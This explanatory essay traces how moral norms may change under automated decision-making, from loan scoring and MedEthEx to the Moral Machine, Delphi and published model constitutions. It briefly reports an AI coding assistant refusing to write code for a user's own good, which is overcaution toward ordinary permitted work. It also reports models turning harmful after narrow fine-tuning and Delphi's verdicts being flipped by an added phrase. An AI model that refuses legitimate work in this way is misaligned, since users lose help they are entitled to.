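# Machine ethics and automated decision-making: how moral norms may change as machines take on more roles

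## What moral norms are and what it means to automate a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person or situation, or a recommendation that determines the decision. Banks, benefit offices, hospitals, employers and carmakers all use such systems for decisions that people once made on their own. Those people worked under moral norms, which are shared rules about right and wrong that people follow partly because they expect others to follow them and to blame those who do not. People who followed these norms assumed that a person would make the decision. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists now study what happens to the norms when a machine does part of the work. One branch of this research, machine ethics, studies whether and how to make machines whose behaviour follows moral norms.

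A woman asks her bank for a loan to repair the van she needs for work. An officer reads her file, notices two missed payments from the previous winter, asks about them, hears that she was ill, and refuses anyway. Some years later, the same bank handles the same request with a scoring system. She fills in a form, and software turns her answers and credit record into a number. The number falls below a cut-off the bank chose in advance, and she receives a letter of refusal.

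She is refused the loan in either case, but the two refusals differ in several ways. The officer judged her himself. With the software, either nobody in particular judges her or the judging took place months earlier, when a team picked the data and a manager set one cut-off for every applicant. The officer also heard about her illness, while the software uses only the facts the form has fields for, and uses them for their statistical link with default. She could ask the officer for his reasons, but if she asks the bank about the software's decision, the clerk who answers may know only the score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the person affected often cannot know how a system reached its output, and when the system learned its patterns from data, even an expert will typically not know which pattern it found. The officer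 also had some discretion to decide that illness is not recklessness and lend her the money, whereas a cut-off allows no such exception unless somebody has written it in beforehand.

The switch to a fixed cut-off also has some benefits, since it gives two identical files the same answer. An officer who could show mercy could also play favourites, and an applicant whose accent he disliked had little protection against him. But whether the bank's customers were better off is a separate question from how the switch affects the norms that the officer worked under. That effect depends on what keeps a norm going.

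### How a norm holds and how it fades

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains norms by the expectations and preferences of the people who follow them. Her formal definition, in the opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, is roughly that a rule for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population knows the rule exists and applies to that situation, and prefers to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation), and that enough other people expect them to follow it and may reward or punish them (a normative expectation). Some people comply only if they anticipate a reward or punishment, while for others it is enough that they find the expectation legitimate.

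Bicchieri distinguishes people who would follow the rule if their expectations held from people who do follow it because their expectations hold. A norm exists when the first group is large enough, so it can exist in a population where hardly anyone follows it.

She uses a standard game to show why expectations matter so much. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs will defect whatever the other does. If a norm of cooperation is in force and the players have the matching expectations, their preferences change. Each now ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. The new game has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the players'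 expectations of each other determine which one they reach.

A norm can therefore weaken without anyone being persuaded to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a community with strict norms of honesty. A single cheat who moves in will meet hostility and perhaps exclusion. But if a large band of thieves moves in, people will in time stop expecting honesty from one another and see no reason to be honest themselves, even if their opinion of honesty has not changed.

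Something similar could happen in the bank. Imagine ten loan officers who all hear applicants out before refusing them, which takes time. One would do it whatever the others did. Another needs to see at least one colleague doing it, another at least two, and so on up to an officer who needs to see all nine. While all ten do it, each sees enough colleagues to continue. Then the bank hands the cases of the officer who needed to see three to software. Each of the nine remaining officers now sees eight colleagues, which is too few for the officer who needed nine, so she stops. The others then see only seven, which is too few for the officer who needed eight. This continues until only three officers still hear applicants out, though none of the officers has come to think that applicants deserve less. If the bank had instead replaced the officer who needed nine, all the others would have kept up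 the practice. The numbers are invented, and real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, but the example follows Bicchieri's point that people differ in how much conformity they need to see.

Automation may also affect a norm by changing how often people face the situations to which it applies. Bicchieri borrows a case from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who in 1972 described the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers with firm norms of sharing and returning favours. The Ik mended leaking roofs at night, so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone with whom they would have to share. They didn't break these norms, but arranged their lives so that the norms seldom applied. A bank that moves all its applications to a website does something comparable, perhaps without meaning to, because an officer who never meets applicants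 never has to hear them out. Bicchieri also holds that people often follow norms automatically, in response to cues that resemble those in past situations. Meeting an applicant and seeing a number on a screen are different cues, so they may well bring different norms to mind.

Accounts of norms differ on whether automating a practice itself threatens the norm behind it. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013; also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that the others do. The definition does not mention actual practice. On their view, software could take over every loan decision and the norm of a fair hearing would survive, as long as enough people still thought applicants deserve one and knew that others thought so too.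 On Bicchieri's view, the loss of the practice would itself threaten the norm. The disagreement is partly about what the word "norm" means, but it affects what researchers would measure.

Bicchieri's theory explains social norms, which she distinguishes from moral norms because people commit themselves to a moral norm unconditionally, at least in principle. Someone who would never kill refrains whether or not the neighbours do. But her theory still applies to some of the rules people call moral, because she classes norms of justice as social norms, which people are willing to keep only if others keep them too. She also grants in a footnote that even respect for human life can give way where people come to expect and condone violence. The rules that automation touches most often (give reasons, hear the other side, make allowance for hardship) look much more like norms of justice than like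 the ban on killing, which would mean that they too can erode.

Researchers who ask people only for their own moral opinions can miss the state of a norm entirely. In a survey of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, every respondent was willing to rent to unmarried couples, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Researchers therefore also have to ask people what they expect others to do and approve of.

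### Social morality, moral truth and three separate questions

So far "norm" has meant something that people actually hold and practise, which philosophers distinguish from what is really right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates a descriptive sense of "morality", the codes of conduct that a society, group or individual accepts, from a normative sense, the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes nearly the same distinction, between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is, and adds that cognitive scientists have mostly studied people's judgments. "Social morality" is a convenient name for the descriptive side, meaning what a society believes and practises about right and wrong. Someone who doubts that there is any moral truth can still study social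 morality, much as an atheist can study religion.

Suppose that in twenty years nearly everyone accepts loan refusals that come without reasons. Social morality will have changed, but it won't follow that such refusals have become right or that they always were. Many widely supported norms have been harmful, including those that discriminated against women.

People tend to confuse three questions about automation. The first is what people will come to think is right, a prediction that history, surveys and experiments can inform. The second is what designers should make machines do, a design question that needs moral argument as well as engineering. The third is whether a given change in norms would be for the better, an evaluation that data cannot settle without some standard of better and worse.

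"People will get used to it" is a forecast, though people often offer it as a defence. Proving that a scoring system ought to give reasons would not show that customers will keep asking for them. An engineer who trains a machine on current moral opinion is in effect judging that opinion good enough to copy, even if she doesn't think of it as a judgment. The answers to these questions affect each other, since if norms are likely to shift, designers have to decide whether a machine should shift with them, but each question needs its own evidence.

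Predictions in this area have a mixed record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists old worries about new technology that now look quaint, such as the fears that trains were too fast for souls and that telephones would destroy personal communication. It also lists the worry that cars would kill children and fundamentally change the landscape, which proved correct and important.

### Degrees of automation

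How far this applies to a decision depends on how much of the decision the machine has taken over. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and artificial agents affect one another, describes a range of current roles for AI systems, which recommend what people read and watch, assist with writing and decisions, moderate online content and allocate resources.

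When a decision is only lightly automated, a machine suggests something and a person accepts or rejects it. For example, a writing assistant proposes a sentence and the writer deletes it. A loan officer with a score on his screen is formally in the same position, since he can approve a loan despite a low score, and he may still meet the applicant in person.

At a higher degree of automation, the machine decides ordinary cases and people review the rest. In content moderation, for example, a filter may remove posts that match its criteria, while a human moderator reviews doubtful cases and complaints. Most removed posts are then taken down without a moderator reading them, though one may do so if the author objects.

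In the most automated cases, no person sees the decision before it takes effect. In March 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant refused to write more code for a user on the grounds that doing so would be completing the user's work and could lead to dependency and less learning. A human tutor might refuse for the same reason, but would have considered the student first. A chatbot's reply ordinarily reaches the user without any employee reading it. The stakes of the coding refusal were low, but an application for credit can also be refused without anyone reviewing it.

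A machine can have more influence over decisions than its formal role suggests. Yasseri and colleagues point out that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even though the system has no human understanding of the role it fills. For example, an officer may be allowed to overrule a software score but have to write a page of justification each time, with forty files due by evening. The software's recommendation then settles nearly every case, so the definition of automated decision-making has to cover recommendations too. Human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop a machine's decision, is likewise more or less effective depending on how much work checking takes.

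### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

Most of the ethics of artificial intelligence treats these systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use. It covers whether the bank may score applicants at all, what data it may collect and what it owes to those it turns down, and the answers are duties for the bank. Machine ethics treats the systems as subjects. It concerns what the scoring system itself should take into account, such as whether it should give weight to an illness or hold back a refusal that would deprive someone of her livelihood. A machine designed to take such considerations into account when it chooses what to do is called an artificial moral agent. The term need not imply that the machine understands anything or deserves blame.

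The ethics of a system's design can differ from the ethics of its use. A bank might install a fair scoring system but use it to avoid speaking to its poorer customers, or it might use a crude system carefully and have an officer review every refusal. Design also affects use, because it makes some uses easier, and therefore more common, than others.

Five positions on automation and moral norms recur in the literature. Supporters of machine ethics argue that machines already act in situations where moral norms apply, so their makers ought to build those norms in. Others answer that some decisions should stay with people however well a machine performs, because part of what matters is that a person makes them. A third group, drawing mainly on history, expects automation to change people's moral beliefs and practices, as earlier technologies did. Critics of efficiency fear that speed, cost and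 measurable output will displace the moral considerations that used to settle some decisions. Defenders of automation reply that human officials were often arbitrary and prejudiced, and that automation can help institutions meet a higher moral standard than people ever did.

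## The case for building moral norms into machines

Supporters of machine ethics begin with decisions that machines already make. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes a drive from Texas to California by the philosopher Colin Allen, one of its authors. When he first tried to use one of his credit cards on the trip, at a fuel pump near the Pacific coast, the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged his account because he was almost 2,000 miles from home and had left no trail of purchases on the way. A clerk removed the flag after he phoned the company and explained.

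Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. They also point to the driverless trains that already ran in Paris, Copenhagen and London. A computer may one day have to steer a runaway train towards either five railway workers or a child. The software of those trains did not represent the moral difference between these choices. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, call such software "ethically blind", meaning that its decisions involve no explicit moral reasoning.

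Ordinary product safety is enough for a toaster because its maker knows nearly everything it will do and can fix the wiring if it catches fire. But Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers may work on a complex system, that separate teams build its parts, and that often nobody can predict how the whole will respond to a new situation. Designers can't settle in advance a case they haven't foreseen, so the system itself would have to detect that an option is likely to harm someone and count that against the option.

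Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that either engineers build some moral decision-making into autonomous systems, or people must stop extending such systems to more activities, including weapons and care. This is a reason to make machines sensitive to moral considerations if people are going to use them in open-ended settings. It leaves open whether people should use them that way, which some philosophers deny for certain decisions. Allen and colleagues accept that people will have to intervene more if artificial moral agents turn out to have clear limits. The argument also does not depend on machines having minds. The stated goal in *Artificial morality* (2005), an earlier paper by the same three, is to design agents that act as if they were moral agents.

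### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Much of the field borrows its vocabulary from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that race camels in Qatar are another example, since they reduce the demand for child riders. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. For instance, a cash machine has to pay out the right amount and often caps what a customer can withdraw in a day.

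Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and must decide whom to help first. Moor's full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can do all this and also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

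The bank's scoring software is an ethical impact agent because its output can leave someone without a van and a living. If engineers prevent it from using an applicant's religion, it also becomes an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit ethical agent, it would have to recognise that an illness explains two missed payments and weigh that against the risk of default.

Moor thinks the field should aim for explicit agents, because full agents may never exist and implicit ones are not enough. He doesn't think a machine needs consciousness for this, any more than a chess program needs it to play good chess. He worries most about common sense, which ethics relies on heavily and which computers largely lacked when he wrote in 2009. He also distinguishes whether a machine can make a decision well from whether it should be allowed to make it. A robot might choose someone's next meal very well,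 but that person could still reasonably want to choose it themselves.

In *Machine Ethics* (2007), Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, give another reason for explicit principles. They argue that a machine that merely behaves well has no principle to justify its actions. Such a justification would probably matter to an applicant who has been refused without explanation. A principle also covers cases that no programmer listed.

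### Rules from above, learning from cases, and hybrids

Engineers can give a machine norms from the top down by writing a rule or theory into its software, which then applies it. The best-known example, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, is fictional. The laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, require it to obey orders that don't conflict with this, and require it to protect itself when doing so doesn't conflict with the other two laws. Asimov's stories show how the laws fail, for instance when two people give a robot conflicting orders. Moor adds that a robot that strictly followed the first law might roam the world preventing harm, or keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk.

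*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each affected person would feel, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

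Suppose an office worker is considering a practical joke that will very likely humiliate one colleague and mildly amuse five others. The victim contributes −2 × 0.8, or −1.6, and the five others contribute 1 × 0.8 each, or 4 in all. The joke scores 2.4 and doing nothing scores 0, so Jeremy recommends the joke. The arithmetic is correct and impartial, but most people would say that the victim has been wronged. Anderson and colleagues reject the theory for a similar reason, because it could permit killing one person to save five. Jeremy also makes the theory look easier to apply than it is, because the user supplies all the predictions. Wallach notes that a machine working alone would need vast knowledge of the world and of human psychology to estimate each action's effects.

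In a bottom-up method, the machine learns without anyone writing the rules, either by trying out actions and receiving rewards for good ones or by studying many examples that people have judged. Children learn morality partly this way, though Allen and colleagues observe that the process is unreliable even in humans. The resulting system can also be hard to inspect. A reviewer of *Moral Machines* saw an ethical advantage in top-down systems because people can understand them more easily.

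Hybrid systems typically fix some principles in advance and let the machine learn how they apply. Designers have to decide which principles the machine must never break (hard constraints) and which can give way (soft constraints). Allen wrote in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that sophisticated hybrids were a long way off, and asked whether a machine with only part of the capacity for moral decisions would be better than one with none. Jeremy suggests that it isn't always better, since an office worker with no program at all might have felt sorry for the victim.

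### A learned rule for refused treatment

Anderson and colleagues built their own small hybrid, MedEthEx, which advises on one medical dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

The framework comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* lists four duties. MedEthEx uses three of them: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. These are what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which people should try to fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross gave no procedure beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and Anderson and colleagues wanted a machine to learn such a procedure.

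They first gave each duty a numerical score. For harm, −2 means an action will probably lead to severe harm that could have been prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Benefit runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, according to the patient's quality of life. Respect for autonomy scores −1 if the worker tries again, +1 if she accepts a refusal that she believes is not fully autonomous, and +2 if she accepts one that is. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from inner obstacles such as pain, medication or irrational fear.

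These scores allow 18 possible cases. The system learned from four of them, using the ethicists' answers. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An antibiotic that would very probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
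| 2. A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

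The software then searched for a rule that would give the right answer in all four cases and never the wrong one. It compares two actions by subtracting the scores of the second from those of the first. The first action is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

- It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
- It trails by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 1 on harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
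- It leads by at least 3 on benefit and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Otherwise she should accept it.

If the man who refuses the antibiotic did so because of a false rumour instead of his religion, the treatment and the danger would be the same, but accepting his refusal would score only +1 on autonomy. Trying again to persuade him would then score 2 points lower than accepting on autonomy, instead of 3, and still 4 points higher on harm. This would meet the rule's third condition, so its advice would change from accepting to trying again, even though none of the four training cases covers this patient.

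The form of the rule matters too. Anderson and colleagues considered giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, but decided that weights could not express how the duties relate. Two of their training cases support this. Trying again should win in case 3, where it leads by 2 on harm and 2 on benefit and trails by 2 on autonomy, so the weights of harm and benefit must together exceed the weight of autonomy. It should lose in case 1, where it leads by 4 on both and trails by 3 on autonomy, so the same two weights must add up to less than three quarters of the weight of autonomy. No set of positive weights can meet both conditions. In this dilemma, a larger benefit from trying again does not override a fully autonomous refusal.

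MedEthEx is an impressive prototype, but it covers only one type of dilemma, and a person could have written its rule by hand. The health worker who enters the scores must still make the hardest judgement, which is whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The system learned from the answers of ethicists who broadly agreed, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn a principle only as far as experts agree about particular cases. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making in the Health-Care Sector* describes a later team's adviser for a wider range of dilemmas, which the team trained on a set of clinical cases.

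### Learning from millions of votes

If experts disagree, a machine might learn from the public instead. The largest attempt to collect people's moral judgments for this purpose is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. Awad and colleagues gathered nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

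The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and several mainly Muslim countries. In the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, the preference for humans over pets was weaker, though still present. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, so their 40 million answers aren't representative of humanity as a whole.

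The website was originally meant to find out how people think about such choices. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using people's answers to make the choices in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argued that although philosophers have not agreed on the true principles of ethics after centuries of debate, a machine can still act on an aggregate of people's opinions.

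The software uses 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. From each person's answers, it estimates how much weight they give each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their ages. An outcome's score for that person is the weighted sum of its features plus some random variation, because people are not perfectly consistent. The model sets the size of the variation so that the chance of preferring one outcome to another depends only on the gap between their average scores. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of one means about 84%. The software then combines the individual models into one model of society. When a car faces a real dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the combined weights. It then takes the one with the highest score, as *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes.

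This can be called a vote, even though nobody votes at the moment of the crash, because of a theorem. Different voting rules can normally produce different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under a large family of rules, including every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never makes an outcome lose because it gained support. The car can therefore compute the scores without simulating an election.

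The theorem takes the combined model as given, but most of the moral difficulty lies in how the software combines people's preferences. Suppose seven voters in ten give a weight of +1 to sparing the younger person and three give −1. The average is +0.4, so if age is all that differs, the car always spares the younger person and the three never get their way. If the voters split five to five, the average is zero, just as it would be if none of them cared about age, so averaging treats deep disagreement as indifference. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that aggregation will cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. It may do so when the mistakes point in different directions, but it cannot remove a prejudice that most voters share.

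Weighted sums also have the limitation that the Andersons' team found. A society might hold that a car must never choose between people by social status, whatever else is at stake. Only a weight of zero on status satisfies that rule, and an average over a million people will rarely be exactly zero, so someone has to impose the rule separately. Noothigattu and colleagues allow for this, because their proposal uses the vote only when no technical option avoids the dilemma and no legal constraint settles it. They also describe a more modest use of public preferences in matching kidney donors with patients. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare types of patient, and used the answers only to break ties among plans that matched the greatest possible number of patients.

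In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray challenged the data from the Moral Machine, which required people to choose whom to sacrifice. When they added the option of treating the two sides equally, most people chose it, and wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status. If a visitor must choose and spares a doctor over a homeless man, the data don't show whether the visitor believes doctors matter more or simply had to pick someone. A machine that learns from forced choices can therefore learn to rank people because of how the questionnaire was designed.

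This changes the norm engineers should try to build in, from a ranking of people to a rule against ranking them. It doesn't settle what the car should do, because a car that can't stop will still hit someone, and "treat them equally" could mean keeping straight, choosing at random or minimising the number of deaths.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a more general problem with using such dilemmas as a benchmark, which is how to tell whether a machine's choice was moral. Agreement with a crowd shows only that the machine has copied the crowd. Allen and colleagues discuss a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to tell which was which. They concede that passing for human may be too low a standard. Moor would ask the machine to justify its decisions and compare its justifications with those of good human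 decision-makers. His test seems the most promising of these, although a machine could learn to give good justifications that have little to do with how it reached its decision.

### From Delphi to published statements of values

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gave short moral verdicts on situations people typed in. They trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements (Jiang et al., 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). It was a bottom-up system on a scale that machine ethicists could not have attempted in 2006, and it handled context better than a fixed list of rules would. For example, it labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child wrong.

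Members of the public soon found that some of Delphi's verdicts repeated prejudices about race and sex, and that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could turn a condemnation into approval. Delphi had learned a great deal about how people talk about right and wrong, but it had no stated principle that a user could check a verdict against. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a paper by Mayo Clinic researchers, tests general-purpose language models on cases about patient autonomy, which MedEthEx also covered.

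Developers of general-purpose models now publish documents that set out how the models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, relies mainly on the model's judgement. It explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for, because Anthropic thinks a model trained on narrow rules may apply them badly in cases they weren't written for. It also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, for cases where Anthropic considers predictability more important than flexibility.

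OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024 and revised several times since, is organised around a chain of command that ranks instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Some rules hold whatever anyone asks, while others are defaults that a business or user can change. The document illustrates many of them with sample replies. When instructions don't cover a case, it leaves the model to interpret them in light of their purpose. Both companies therefore combine rules with judgement, though Anthropic's document relies more on judgement.

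In the older vocabulary, both are hybrids, because people write the norms down and training on examples is supposed to instil them. The second step is less certain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code. Some of them began to give harmful advice and endorse violence in answer to unrelated questions, though the training examples had mentioned neither. A published document is good evidence of what a company wants a model to do, but much weaker evidence of what the model will do.

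### What happens to a norm once it is in a machine

Unlike the norms that loan officers follow, a norm that engineers build into a machine is usually written down, or at least the procedure for learning it is. Every copy of the machine applies the same version, and the norm doesn't depend on the expectations that Bicchieri considers essential to social norms among people. The officers in the earlier example stopped hearing applicants out because each needed to see enough colleagues hearing them out too. Software that asks every applicant about missed payments before refusing will keep asking even if every officer has stopped.

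Such stability protects bad or outdated norms as effectively as good ones. Moor describes an imaginary program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It does useful work until the end of 1999 and then causes harm, although nobody has changed the code. Moral norms can go out of date in a similar way. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine had recently moved away from paternalism towards giving patients a more active role, and their scores for autonomy reflect this. If an earlier team had trained the same software on the judgements of paternalistic doctors, it might have learned to challenge nearly every refusal. A hospital that installed it would have kept receiving that advice while its own doctors were changing their minds.

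Human norms often change through exceptions. A loan officer lends to a woman who has been ill, the loan goes well, and a colleague tries the same. Ten officers with somewhat different habits are running small experiments all the time, usually without knowing it, but a bank that uses one scoring rule in a thousand branches gets none unless it sets them up on purpose. A mistake in that rule also affects applicants at every branch at once, rather than only one officer's applicants.

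People can revise a written norm more openly than a habit. If an officer habitually distrusts people with a certain accent, nobody can find a clause to change or set a date for the habit to end. The rule in MedEthEx is four lines long, and if a new case shows that one line gives the wrong answer, the training software changes that line. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes as generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases and repeating. The published documents of Anthropic and OpenAI allow something similar on a larger scale, since anyone can compare two versions and object to a change. A system like Delphi doesn't allow this because its norms are held in weights rather than in lines that people can read.

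People can be free to criticize a machine's norms and still have no share in deciding them. Anyone who follows a human norm can start to change it by acting differently and putting up with the disapproval, but only the owner can change a norm in a machine. Wallach observes that the values in such systems are largely those of the engineers who build them or the companies that employ them. Whether a norm stays fixed depends a good deal on whether the owner hears about the cases where it goes wrong and has some reason to act on them. Allen got his credit card back because he could phone a clerk who had the power to remove the flag, but the clerk corrected only his account and the rule that had flagged it stayed the same.

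## The case for keeping some decisions from machines

A better rule might have prevented Allen's trouble at the fuel pump, and few people think a human should approve every purchase of petrol. But critics of machine ethics hold that a person should make some other decisions, however good the machine's rule is.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made this case early. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient do most of the talking. The program searched each sentence for keywords and turned what it found into a question. It ranked "everybody" above "I", for instance, so it might respond to a complaint about everybody by asking who in particular the user had in mind. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum on his surprise at how quickly people became emotionally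 involved with this simple program.

### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A bank's lending software decides in this sense when it compares a borrower's score with a cut-off. The manager who set the cut-off had to choose how many honest but unlucky borrowers the bank would turn away to avoid a given number of bad loans. No calculation could settle that without a prior view of how much each outcome mattered.

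Weizenbaum thought that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as the rulings of judges and the judgements of psychiatrists, but not because he assumed computers were stupid. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by a leading AI researcher, he repeats that he sees no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could reach. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) adds that he was willing to consider a computer with a sense of itself a kind of animal.

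Weizenbaum had two reasons for keeping some decisions from machines, and the second is more lasting. The first was that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so people should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. He limits this objection to the present by using the word "now" twice in the passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), and a wise machine would remove it. The second was that computers reach even correct decisions of this kind "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A computer learns about the world differently from a child growing up among people, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which must narrow the gap, but they have not had human experiences such as being ill or losing sleep over a debt.

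In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat the members of a remote community better than any of them could. Moor's main example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It asked the physician about laboratory results and allergies, applied more than 200 rules, and could explain why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear. If it means the justifications a computer offers, people can read and judge them, and nobody can know in advance that they will all be bad.

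Moor considered and rejected several general bans on computer decision-making. He would sometimes let computers make decisions that people would like to make themselves, if this saves many lives. He would also let them take over dull or dangerous work that people do slightly better. He would even let them make decisions that people can't override, for example if accident rates soar whenever drivers overrule their cars. He would bar computers only from deciding what people's basic goals and values should be and how to rank them.

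He thought this excluded very little, because people rarely change their basic values, but it may exclude more than he supposed. A benefit office that lets software determine how many wrongful refusals to accept for the sake of speed has handed over a decision about priorities, though nobody there would call that a change of basic values.

Moor's point about competence is convincing, but Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy doesn't depend on competence. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with such therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but also does harm. He feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would do too much damage to human culture. Part of this is a forecast about social morality, which evidence could support or refute,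 and the rest is the moral claim that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them.

### Acting for the right reasons

Philosophers have since tried to say more exactly what a machine's decision would lack even if it were correct. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. One is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that applies rules will make moral mistakes. This is a stronger objection to top-down systems like Jeremy than to bottom-up ones like Delphi.

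Their other objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision to kill is morally defective unless whoever makes it acts for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, which requires attitudes such as beliefs.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore there is a moral objection to leaving a decision to kill to a machine, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would pick.

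To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates, though he attacks only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but not for any moral reason. Most people would be uneasy about an army that sent either man to fight. Armies can't screen out every such recruit, but Purves and colleagues see an important difference between foreseeing that a few will get through and adopting a policy of deploying such fighters in large numbers, as an army would by using autonomous weapons.

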